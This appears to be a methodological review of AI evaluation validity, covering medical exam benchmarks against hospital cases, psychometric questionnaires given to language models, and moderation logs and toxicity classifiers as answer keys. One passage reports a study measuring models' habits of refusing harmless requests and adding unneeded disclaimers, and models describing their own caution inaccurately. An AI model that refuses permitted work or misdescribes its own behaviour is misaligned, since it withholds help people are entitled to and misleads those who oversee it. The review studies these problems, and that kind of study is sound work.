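Reviews with other samples give higher figures. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, 45 of 187 studies (24.1%) used real patient data, and another 48 didn't describe their data well enough to tell. Eye specialists may find it easier to share suitable records. Alaa and colleagues found that 60% of the 100 most-cited papers on medical language models relied on benchmarks built from exams, while 40% used hospital data. Exam questions were less common in *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, where 37.3% of 142 studies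 used them and 56.3% had medical professionals judge the answers. The studies with professional judges didn't necessarily involve patients, because a professional can also judge a model's answer to an invented question.

Alaa and colleagues argue that anyone who offers an exam as a measure of clinical ability should first test it against clinical work. They propose three checks from the older psychological literature on validity: whether scores predict performance on real cases, whether the questions cover what doctors deal with, and whether models that rank high on the exam also rank high in practice. Hospitals could run these checks on their own records and publish only the results, without sharing private data.

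To show that this is feasible, they tested MedQA at a large academic medical centre. Each correct answer in MedQA is a drug or a diagnosis, so for each question they found 10 patients whose doctors had written that answer in the assessment and plan section of their notes. They tested seven models on both the questions and the patient cases.

They also report how often a model was right about the patients when it had answered the matching exam question correctly. They call this figure α and conclude that MedQA predicts little, because α is not much higher than a model's accuracy on all the patient cases. But that overall accuracy already includes the cases behind α. A clearer comparison is with β, the accuracy on patient cases whose exam question the model got wrong. If *p* is the model's exam score, and every question counts equally, then:

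accuracy on all patient cases = *p*α + (1 − *p*)β

For Llama 3, *p* is 0.54, α is 0.56 and the overall accuracy is 0.48, so β is (0.48 − 0.54 × 0.56) / 0.46, or about 0.39. The last column below gives β for all seven models. I calculated these values from rounded figures, so they could be off by a few points.

| Model | MedQA | All patient cases | Exam question right (α) | Exam question wrong (β) |
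|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

For most of these models, a correct exam answer predicts better performance on patients with the same diagnosis or drug. PMY MedLlama was right for about 45% of patients when it had answered the matching exam question correctly, and for about 9% when it hadn't. Some of this gap may exist only because certain conditions are easy to recognise in any setting. Even so, MedQA looks more informative than Alaa and colleagues conclude.

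Their other criticism, that the exam did not identify the best model, is better supported. PMY MedLlama came first on MedQA but tied for fourth on the patient cases, while Llama 3 came second to last on MedQA and first on the patient cases. Across the seven models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.06, which is effectively zero. GPT-4 scored lower on the patient cases because it often gave no answer, possibly for reasons unrelated to medical knowledge, but excluding it raises the correlation only to about 0.2. Seven models are too few to establish whether exam scores predict performance with patients, and all seven are now old.

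Every model also scored lower on the patient cases than on the exam. Alaa and colleagues think the missing answer options are a likely reason. Hospital notes also contain many more medical concepts than exam questions, and much of what they record is irrelevant to the decision. MedQA focuses more on diagnosis and has fewer questions about treatment than real practice would call for. The matching was crude because two patients with the same diagnosis can present very differently, so some patient cases may have been harder for reasons no exam could capture.

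An exam score is therefore best read as evidence of what a model knows when somebody else has gathered the facts. All three models in Bean and colleagues' study could pass the exam questions, and given a complete scenario they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. With the same information, they chose the right level of care only 56% of the time, so a high score doesn't predict good performance on every decision, even when the patient is fully described. A low score is easier to interpret, because a model that doesn't know a condition is unlikely to suggest it to a patient. Nearly all current models score high, so a developer can no longer learn much from the exam about which one to trust with patients.

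## Does a human test measure the same thing in a model?

A model's exam score at least shows how many questions it got right, but psychological questionnaires have no right answers. A person rates statements such as "I worry about things" from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and psychologists average the ratings to estimate a trait such as neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or upset. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to models. Some use the results as alignment evaluations, for example by treating a high score for risk-taking or sexism as a warning about how a model will behave.

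Using a human test to measure a trait in a model only works if the model's answers reflect that trait the way people's answers do. Psychologists call this measurement invariance and test for it before comparing groups of people.

### From a trait to a score

A latent trait is a construct, such as extraversion, that psychologists infer from a person's answers to a set of items, which are the individual statements or questions. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a standard equation for the answer to one item:

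*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*

- *X* is the answer, such as 4 on the 1–5 scale.
- *ξ* (xi) is the respondent's true level of the trait.
- *λ* (lambda) is the item's loading, or how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit.
- *α* (alpha) is the intercept, the answer to expect when *ξ* is zero.
- *ε* (epsilon) is everything else that affects the answer, such as misreading the statement.

A test is measurement invariant if respondents with the same *ξ* have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, *F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*), where *F* is the distribution and *g* is the group. A person and a model with equal *ξ* may still answer differently because of *ε*. But once we know *ξ*, knowing whether the respondent is a person or a model should not help us predict the answer.

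Researchers usually check this in steps, as *Exchange and Communal Orientations (ECO) scale* does when comparing Polish and American responses to a questionnaire about relationships. Each level in the table includes the requirements of the one above it.

| Level | What has to be equal | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Structure: which items reflect which traits | No scores yet |
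| Metric | Loadings (*λ*) | How the trait relates to other traits or outcomes |
| Scalar | Intercepts (*α*) | Average scores |

Suppose the loading *λ* is 0.5 for both people and models, but the intercept *α* is 1 for people and 2 for models. A person and a model with the same trait level, *ξ* = 4, would score 3 and 4, so the model would wrongly appear to have more of the trait. If *ξ* rose by 2 for each, both scores would rise by 1. Equal loadings are therefore enough for studying how a trait varies with something else, but not for comparing a model's average with a person's. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) requires scalar invariance, or its equivalent for fixed rating scales, before anyone interprets such a comparison.

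Sühr and colleagues estimated the loading on open-mindedness of a personality questionnaire item, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". It was 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring the loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, which is 36% for people and about 6% for GPT-4.

100 runs of one model are not much like 100 people, which weakens the comparison. The runs differ only because the model picks its words partly at random, and on 18 of the 60 items the answers were identical in every run. Other researchers create variety by telling a model to play different characters, or by testing dozens of models and treating each as one respondent. Testing many models is the most useful approach for deciding whether a questionnaire can tell one model from another.

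### How a constant answer can pass for a personality

Many questionnaires include reversed items, where agreement indicates less of the trait. "I keep my cool" is a reversed item for neuroticism. To put all the answers on one scale, the scorer subtracts the answer to a reversed item from 6.

A respondent who answers 5 to everything scores 5 on a normal item and 6 − 5 = 1 on a reversed item, so with equal numbers of each the average is 3. Someone who always answers 2 scores 2 and 4, which also averages 3. In a human sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, the average trait scores ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so a respondent who ignored every statement would look like a typical person.

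The raw answers reveal the difference. Let *N* be the average raw answer to the normal items and *R* the average raw answer to the reversed ones. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the trait from the response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale whatever the item says:

trait = 3 + (*N* − *R*)/2

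bias = (*N* + *R*)/2 − 3

An anxious person might average 4.5 on the normal items and 1.5 on the reversed ones, which gives a trait score of 4.5 and no bias. A respondent who always answers 5 gets a trait score of 3 and a bias of 2.

An early study, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023), had already found this problem in models. The researchers gave three models a 50-item questionnaire that 1,015,342 people had answered online. After scoring the answers, they subtracted each respondent's average on reversed items from their average on normal items. The result is 4 for someone who always answers 5. It was close to zero for the average person, 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and 0.6 for GPT-4. GPT-4's figure was higher than 89% of people's, which is unusual but not proof of a difference.

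Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, on a 300-item questionnaire and compared them with 20,993 people. Five models, all open, gave the same answer to every item. For the whole group, the researchers calculated the correlation between *N* and *R*. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those with a high *N* have a low *R*, and positive if they differ mainly in bias, because *N* and *R* then rise together.

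For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models. The share of variation due to bias is (1 + correlation)/2, so bias accounted for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of the differences between models. Across all five traits, it accounted for 9% to 16% of the differences between people and 81% to 90% of the differences between models.

If models differ little in the trait, even a modest bias will account for most of the differences between them, so these shares don't mean that every model's answers are mostly bias. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias was no larger than a person's on two of the five traits and about double on two others. Stronger models seem to be less biased, but ten models are too few for firm conclusions.

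Response bias also makes a common quality check unreliable. The check uses a statistic called Cronbach's alpha to measure whether the answers to a questionnaire's items rise and fall together. For the models, alpha was 0.85 to 0.96 on questionnaires with few or no reversed items, which a psychologist would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. It fell to about zero when the questionnaires had a balance of normal and reversed items.

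### The missing five factors

Most personality questionnaires are based on the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The evidence for these traits comes largely from factor analysis, a method for finding groups of items whose answers vary together. When people answer the BFI-2, a widely used 60-item questionnaire, the items form five groups that match the traits.

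Sühr and colleagues had their three models complete the BFI-2 while playing various characters, and collected 100 completed questionnaires for each set-up. The five groups of items did not appear for any model in any set-up, so the questionnaire failed at the configural level, which comes before testing for equal loadings. *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) reports a similar failure for OpenAI models. In *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), a short version of the BFI-2 also gave no interpretable factors for conversational agents, and the first factor mixed items from four of the five traits.

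*MindShift* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the MMPI, a long questionnaire used by clinicians, is valid for models. Its evidence is that when a prompt described a character with more or less of some trait, the scores of large models moved in the expected direction 95% to 100% of the time. This shows that the models understand the items well enough to play a part, but not that the test measures traits of the models themselves, since a cheerful person could also answer as a gloomy one on request. The MMPI's built-in checks for careless answering were more useful, because they flagged the models whose results were unreliable.

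### One pattern across 45 questionnaires

If the questionnaires don't separate the traits they were designed for, the differences between models must come from something else. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of these differences by giving 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, empathy, values and well-being. They showed each model one item at a time, summarised each questionnaire in a single score, and then used principal component analysis to find the combination of scores that captures the most variation.

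The first component explained 47.1% of the variation between models, and the second only 12.0%. So we can infer a good deal about a model's answers to questionnaires on different subjects from its position on this single scale. GPT-5.4-Pro was at one end of the scale and Command-R7B, a small model, was at the other. Models from the same company could be far apart, as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were.

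Plisiecki and colleagues think the component partly reflects how readily a model claims to have feelings and bodily sensations. They had three psychology students rate 300 of the items and could use 289 in the analysis. Items about inner life tended to fall at one end of the component and socially desirable items at the other. Together, the six properties the students rated explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were tied to the component, so most of it is still unexplained. Some of it could come from the response bias that Meyer and colleagues measured.

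The 47.1% figure is also easy to overinterpret. Plisiecki and colleagues built each summary score from the strongest pattern in the models' own answers instead of using the questionnaires' official scoring, so the figure doesn't describe the scores that other studies report. We also can't say how unusual such a large component is without the same analysis of human answers, because people who are often distressed would also give related answers to many of these questionnaires.

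### Do the answers predict what a model does?

For an alignment evaluation, the structure of the answers matters less than whether they predict behaviour. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested this for sexism, racism and morality. They gave 17 models an established questionnaire on each subject and then a related task:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men with matching ages and occupations. The researchers counted stereotyped words.
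- For racism, they recommended neighbourhoods to people moving to a new city. The prompts differed only in whether the person was black or white, and the researchers compared how prosperous the recommended areas were.
- For morality, they gave advice on everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which moral values the advice favoured.

The questionnaires passed one standard check, reproducing three relationships known from human studies. For example, models that scored higher for sexism also tended to score higher for racism, with a correlation of 0.47. But the scores did not predict how the models behaved in the tasks. The correlations were negative for sexism and racism, and weak or negative overall. Within a model family, larger models tended to get lower racism scores but show more bias in their housing recommendations.

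Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. A developer who relied on the questionnaire could then release a biased model because it scored well.

The racism result is more convincing than the sexism result, because the word count used to measure sexism is flawed. Its list of "communal" words, which count as stereotypically female, includes "him" and "her" but not "his". A letter about a woman therefore gets extra points each time it uses "her" where a letter about a man would use "his". The models' sexism rankings on the task depend partly on how often they use pronouns, which no questionnaire should be expected to predict. Each subject also had only one task, and one of the 17 models could not follow the task instructions.

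Models' answers to a cultural values questionnaire also seem to be a poor guide to what they write about concrete situations. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that compared the two in the same models and found a median correlation of 0.04.

### Do models differ from one another in what a test measures?

Invariance can fail between two models as well as between models and people. MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Sühr and colleagues point out that extra training on law would therefore raise a model's overall score more than extra training on chemistry, though nobody would say the law training made the model more intelligent.

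In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) audited the benchmark using answers from 1,000 open models, 869 of them distinct. They estimated each model's ability separately for STEM subjects and for all other subjects. The two abilities correlated at 0.965. Because this is below 1, they conclude that MMLU does not measure a single ability and that its overall score mainly reflects recall of facts instead of reasoning.

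The correlation of 0.965 hardly supports that. Its square is 0.93, so the two abilities share 93% of their variation, and 83.5% of the models were about equally good at both. With 14 million answers, a study can detect a difference too small to matter much in practice to most users.

Paquin and Jain also tested whether the same wording features make a question hard in both groups of subjects. One of the nine features, the density of names, clearly had a different effect in STEM questions. The strictest joint test of all nine gave a p-value of 0.060, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

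Of the top 50 models overall, 11 are not in the top 50 for STEM. The paper presents this as a practical warning, but an average of 11 models also dropped out in its own control, which used random groups of subjects of about the same size. We would therefore expect the same result from any similar split.

STEM isn't a good stand-in for reasoning either. College biology counts as STEM but requires a lot of recall, and formal logic counts as non-STEM. The audit supports the modest recommendation of checking the STEM score when choosing a model for STEM work, especially since a few models were much better at STEM than expected from their overall scores.

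A correlation of 0.965 doesn't prove there is only one ability either. The models ranged from 3.2 million to over 180 billion parameters, and large models trained on more data do better at almost everything, so two different abilities could correlate strongly in such a mixed group. Paquin and Jain also acknowledge that comparing two sets of questions does not establish whether a score means the same thing for two different models. When they compared model families in a supplementary check, they found that some questions were harder for one family than for another of equal ability.

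### Should human tests be used on AI at all?

Sühr and colleagues argue that people should stop evaluating AI with human tests. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not indicate death as it does in a person. Test developers chose the items and scoring to suit a particular human population, so a model's score has no established meaning until someone repeats that work for models. Sühr and colleagues add that a "human-like" average is weak evidence of a human-like trait, since a respondent who always gives the same answer can achieve it.

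Exact invariance often fails between groups of people too, particularly in surveys that cover many countries, so one could argue that it is too high a standard for models. Researchers have responded with looser tests, and *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* compares exact with approximate invariance in a European survey. Approximate invariance may well be good enough for models, but it only helps when loadings or intercepts differ slightly. The personality studies found that the five-factor structure itself was missing, and *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains that scores cannot be compared between groups when the structure differs.

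The argument is also much stronger for traits than for tasks. A model that answers 95% of a medical exam correctly has done so whether or not it has anything like a doctor's knowledge. Lin does not require invariance when researchers use a model as a tool, for example to sort texts into categories, or when they study one model without comparing it with others. In these cases, they need to show that the model does the task accurately. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing models with people on human tests can offer insights into what models can do, so their title is broader than their argument.

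A claim that a model can do a task still needs evidence that its success carries over to similar tasks. Lin describes a test of whether GPT-4 could work out what a character in a story believes. The model was right 97.5% of the time when an object was in a box, but never when the object was on the box. A comparison with people also goes beyond the task if it implies that the model is equally competent, as GPT-4's bar exam percentile did.

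A third reply is that a score can be useful without meaning what it means in people. If models with high scores for risk-taking reliably took more risks, a developer could use the questionnaire as a warning sign without deciding whether models have personalities. This is right in principle, and researchers can check whether scores predict behavior. So far, questionnaire scores mostly have not. Exam questions have done somewhat better. In the hospital study by Alaa and colleagues, most models did better with patients whose matching exam question they had answered correctly.

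Comparing models only with each other is a more modest use, and Sühr and colleagues accept it for benchmarks. Didenko and colleagues offer some support from a test of cultural values that uses scenarios written for models. The ranking of 20 models stayed much the same across topics and roles, even when scores moved by more than a fifth of the scale. For the 11 models that also took the test in Russian, the ranking was similar in both languages, though a stable ranking doesn't show what the test measures.

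Sühr and colleagues propose developing tests specifically for AI. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) describes one such test, a questionnaire about habits that models are known for, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. The answers of 25 models formed five clear factors, which reappeared when Contreras repeated the analysis on a second set of runs. Then 151 people rated samples of the same models' responses to ordinary requests.

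The average correlation between the models' descriptions of themselves and the human ratings was 0.09. The highest was 0.40, for wordiness, though with 25 models even that could be chance. For caution, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it slightly more guarded. The raters agreed much better with a panel of AI judges, with an average correlation of 0.51, so the models did differ in ways observers could see.

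Writing new items for AI therefore doesn't solve the problem if the test still relies on a model's descriptions of itself. Jung and colleagues recommend tests that resemble a model's real tasks, while still using psychological theory to decide which behaviours to look for. A test for sexism would have the model write the reference letters, and researchers would count the words in them more carefully.

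## What do moderation logs record, and what do they leave out?

A model's answers about itself are a poor guide to its behaviour, so many evaluators prefer to test it on real posts and conversations. Online platforms hold huge collections of these, and evaluators can use the decisions in the platforms' moderation logs as reference answers.

### How a post gets into the log

*Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (Bonagiri, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that users or automated systems first flag a post as possibly harmful, and a human moderator then decides whether it breaks the platform's policy. Some platforms also let software make the decision. On the social network Bluesky, Hive's classifiers assign six of the nine main labels, including those for pornography and self-harm, and human moderators assign the other three, which cover rudeness, intolerance and threats.

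Whoever moderates a post has to apply one platform's rules, and the volume of posts leaves little time for each case. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,000 in Meta's. They also collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts and 11.9 million moderation labels from March to December 2025.

The public record of a moderation decision can contain very little information. When a moderator on the discussion site Reddit removes a comment, the site replaces its text with "[removed]". A researcher who saved the original can tell that a moderator removed it, but not which rule it broke or whether another moderator would have left it up.

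In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) used removals like these to test GPT-3.5. For each of 95 Reddit communities, they took 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 that had stayed up. They gave the model the community's rules and asked whether it would remove each comment. It agreed with the moderators 64% of the time in the median community, but only 38.5% of the time in one where experts answer science questions.

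The comments were from 2016 and 2017, but the rules came from a Reddit service that lists a community's current rules, so the model may have judged some comments by rules written years later.

Missing context caused many of the errors. In a later experiment, Kumar and colleagues took 4,131 comments that the model had misjudged and showed it the comment each one was replying to. This corrected 35% of the errors. The net gain is probably smaller, because they reran only the errors and so could not measure how many correct decisions the added context would have made wrong.

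### Posts that nobody reviewed

Moderation logs contain no decision about most posts, because moderators see only what a user or a classifier has flagged. Everything else stays up whether or not it breaks a rule. This is the selective-labels problem, which arises when an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. In the standard example, a court learns whether a defendant would commit another crime only if a judge releases the defendant. Studies of bar exams have the same problem, since researchers cannot observe how candidates who failed would have represented clients.

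A moderation log doesn't distinguish posts that were judged safe from posts that nobody judged. An evaluator who counts every unlabelled post as safe will therefore mark a model wrong for flagging a harmful post that people overlooked.

Majumdar and colleagues measured how much Bluesky's log leaves out. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, has four sets of 1,000 posts. Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well (0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

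| Set | How the researchers chose the posts | Judged unsafe | Labelled by Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random from all posts | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Moderated | Evenly across the nine labels | 83.7% | 100% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts most similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% | 0% |
| Safe | From verified organisations | 0% | 0% |

The researchers measured the 83.7% on a sample with equal numbers of posts for each label. Some labels are probably much more common than others, so the figure is not the accuracy of the whole log. The researchers also judged each post only by its text and images, while a moderator may have known about the surrounding conversation.

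The near-moderated posts show the selective-labels problem most clearly, because a test built from the log would count all 346 unsafe ones as safe. The researchers picked these posts because they resembled moderated ones, so we can't conclude that a third of all unlabelled posts are unsafe.

The random posts give a better idea of the overall rate. Of 1,000 posts, 27 were unsafe and Bluesky had labelled 6. If all 6 were among the 27, as the reported precision of 100% implies, Bluesky caught 22% of the unsafe posts, though the paper reports 12%. Either way, Bluesky missed most of them. Because the sample contained only 27 unsafe posts, their true share on Bluesky could be anywhere from about 1.9% to 3.9%.

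The moderated posts were also a poor test for comparing models. Majumdar and colleagues scored four current models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe posts that the model flags). All four scored 0.92 on the moderated posts, but a program that flagged every post would have scored 0.91. On the random posts, the models' scores ranged from 0.41 for GPT-5.6 to 0.60 for Gemini 3.5.

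### Why precision falls in ordinary traffic

Test builders often use equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, as Kumar and colleagues did with Reddit comments and Bonagiri and colleagues did with YouTube videos. Real traffic contains far fewer harmful items, and this changes what a flag means. Let *t* be the share of unsafe posts that a classifier catches, *f* the share of safe posts that it wrongly flags, and *π* the share of all posts that are unsafe, which is called the prevalence. Then:

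precision = *tπ* / (*tπ* + *f*(1 − *π*))

A classifier's precision depends on how common unsafe posts are, even when its error rates stay the same. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of unsafe posts and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. In a balanced set of 1,000 posts, it flags 450 unsafe posts and 25 safe ones, so its precision is 94.7%. If 2.7% of 10,000 posts are unsafe, as in the random Bluesky sample, it catches 243 of the 270 unsafe posts but also flags about 487 of the 9,730 safe ones, so its precision is only 33.3%.

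This calculation assumes that *t* and *f* stay the same from one set to another, but often they don't. Gemini 3.5 caught 97% of the unsafe posts in the moderated set but 67% of those in the random set. Its scores also imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.5% of the safe random posts and about two thirds of the safe moderated ones. The safe moderated posts looked bad enough for Bluesky to label, so they are much harder to judge than ordinary safe posts.

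Low prevalence and selective labels can also combine to distort a result. Kumar and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on new comments from 62 Reddit communities, where moderators removed about 2% of comments on average. The model's precision fell from 83% on the balanced data to 6.2% on these comments.

Prevalence explains most of the drop. The balanced results imply that the model wrongly flagged about 9% of the comments that had stayed up. With that error rate and the model's 29% recall on the new comments, the formula gives a precision of about 6%.

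But the model may have been right about many of the comments that it flagged and moderators left up. When Kumar and colleagues examined such comments in a world news community, they agreed with the model on 48% of them, including a plain insult to another user. If the 48% held in every community, the model's true precision on the new comments would be about 51%. They also cite a study of an earlier system, Crossmod, which found that moderators would have removed 95% of the comments that Crossmod flagged and they had missed. We can't tell from the log alone whether most of the model's flags were mistakes.

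### Labels that people add afterwards

One way to avoid selective labels is to have people label every item later. About 50 English-language news sites used a commenting tool called Civil Comments from 2015 to 2017. When the tool shut down, its operators released an archive of the public comments, which included "civility" labels from the commenters, according to TensorFlow's documentation. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, then had crowd workers label the comments for toxicity.

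*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes a dataset in which workers rated 1.8 million comments as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic", and 8% of the comments came out as toxic. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) reports that most comments had up to ten raters and a few had more. The dataset stores the share of raters who called a comment toxic, so it preserves disagreement that a moderation log would lose. A researcher who keeps only the majority view loses that information too, because a 6–4 split then looks the same as a unanimous verdict.

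The workers who labeled the comments followed Jigsaw's guidelines, not a news site's rules, so their labels don't show what any site allowed. One public version of the data, TensorFlow's *jigsaw unintended bias*, has a separate field that marks each comment as approved or rejected, which appears to record the original platform's decision. An evaluator who used that field as the answer key would be testing whether a model predicts approval, not whether it agrees with the workers' labels.

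Jigsaw also trained a classifier, Perspective API, on comments that people had labelled for toxicity, and offered it as a free service from 2017. It gives a text a score from 0 to 1 that predicts how raters would judge it. Civil Comments contains judgments raters actually made, while a moderation log records the actions a platform took.

### Perspective as a judge of what models write

Publishers used Perspective to help moderate readers' comments, and researchers soon used it to evaluate models too. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) identifies 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models.

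*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages and cut each one in half. Models wrote 25 continuations of each opening, and a continuation counted as toxic if Perspective scored it above 0.5. GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation for about half of the non-toxic openings.

The researchers checked whether Perspective, a classifier trained on human comments, also works on model-generated text. They rated 100 human-written documents and 100 GPT-2 texts themselves, and agreed with Perspective on 88% of the human documents and 80% of the GPT-2 texts. With samples this small, that difference could be chance. The correlation between their ratings and Perspective's scores also fell, from 0.83 for the human documents to 0.65 for the GPT-2 texts. That drop is harder to attribute to chance, but the GPT-2 texts may simply have varied less in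 toxicity.

Gehman and colleagues read a toxicity score as the probability that a text is toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw scaled the scores on data with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, so they can be read that way only for an even mix. In such a mix, a text that scores 0.9 has a 90% chance of being toxic. In Civil Comments, where 8% of comments are toxic, the same score would mean a chance of about 44%.

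Perspective's first version often gave high scores to harmless text about certain groups. Borkan and colleagues tested it on 77,000 simple sentences built around 50 identity terms. A toxic sentence about another group scored higher than a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" only 43% of the time, worse than chance. Jigsaw added harmless examples to the training data, and a later version got 91% of these comparisons right. The change also helped with short real comments, but made much less difference on real comments overall.

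The bias came largely from the training data. In Civil Comments, 28% of the comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. If the training data has the same pattern, a classifier can reduce its errors by treating any mention of homosexuality as a sign of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues also cite studies that found that African-American English is flagged too often, and a score of 0.10 for an abusive Hindi word whose English equivalent scored 0.97. A model that discusses gay rights or writes in African-American English can therefore look more toxic than one that does neither. Some developers also used Perspective to filter their training data, and an evaluation with the same tool cannot show what the filter wrongly removed.

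Jigsaw retrained its toxicity classifier over the years and did not announce every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts openings for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number classified as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text says 49%), although the openings themselves had not changed.

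Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a large public benchmark that was about six months old. The main toxicity score changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. The average change in the score was small and the least toxic models stayed near the top, so rescoring mostly affected comparisons between models with similar scores. They recommend rescoring a fixed control set of texts whenever someone adds a new model, and rescoring all the earlier models if the control set's scores have changed.

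That remedy will soon be unavailable. Jigsaw will close the service on 31 December 2026 and is not offering help with moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which researchers can use as a fixed reference, but nobody will be able to score a new model's output in the same way after the closure.

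Hartmann and colleagues say we know so much about Perspective's faults partly because Jigsaw published its own tests and data. Closed competitors may be no better. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, lets users request the "latest" version, so the model behind that name can change too.

### Seven policies and one decision

A test can also go wrong by combining labels that came from different rules. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) took about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks and converted every label to either "flag" or "don't flag". But the harmful items are immoral actions in one benchmark, dangerous requests to a chatbot in another, and insulting statements about a group in a third.

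The combined test shows something that a single accuracy figure would hide:

| Model | Accuracy | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 82.7% | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 67.8% | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6% | 84.8% | 7.7% |

A platform that used OLMo would leave most harmful content up, while one that used Llama would remove most harmless content. Dropping any one of the seven benchmarks did not change the main models' order on this measure, so the difference doesn't depend on a single policy.

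It is harder to tell how many of the errors are real. To check the conversion, Hu had two AI models relabel 150 items under each benchmark's own policy. They agreed closely with the converted labels, which shows that the labels fit the policies they came from. But the models under test got the same general instruction for every item, so a model would be marked wrong for not flagging a description of an immoral action, even if it classified the action itself as immoral. Hu's separate results for each benchmark are safer to interpret than the average.

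Evidence from Bluesky suggests that the wording of a policy matters a good deal. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models detailed rules instead of one-line descriptions of the labels, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and agreed better with the human verdicts. Llama Guard, which was trained to recognise unsafe chatbot conversations, scored an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44. A model that applies one policy well may therefore apply another poorly. Harmlessness labels in preference data also depend on their guidelines.

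Even a single benchmark can mix several rules. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) separates three questions: whether a text contains offensive language, whether its author means harm, and whether it gives usable instructions for causing harm. One of the paper's datasets is ToxicChat, which contains real conversations between users and AI systems and is different from the ToxiChat in Safety-Flag. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 99% of the unsafe texts under ToxicChat's original label. It caught 16% of the texts that should have counted when asked only about harmful intent, and 29% when asked only about usable instructions.

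The low figures are somewhat uncertain because a language model (GPT-4.1) scored the texts and fixed formulas turned its scores into the new labels. On another dataset, from OpenAI, labels made this way matched the original ones 70% to 86% of the time. GPT-5.2 also did much better on ToxicChat, catching 73% for intent and 65% for instructions. Still, a high score on the original label doesn't show that a model can apply each rule separately.

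The OpenAI dataset covers sexual content, hate, violence and harassment. Zhang and colleagues don't say where the texts came from, so the dataset's name alone doesn't show that people typed them into ChatGPT. Unless an evaluator can establish the source, a score on the dataset is evidence about those categories but not about OpenAI's traffic.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI does use its own traffic in other evaluations. Its system cards report results on "Challenging Prompts", prompts from real ChatGPT conversations that led earlier models to misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) compares this approach with using ordinary conversations.

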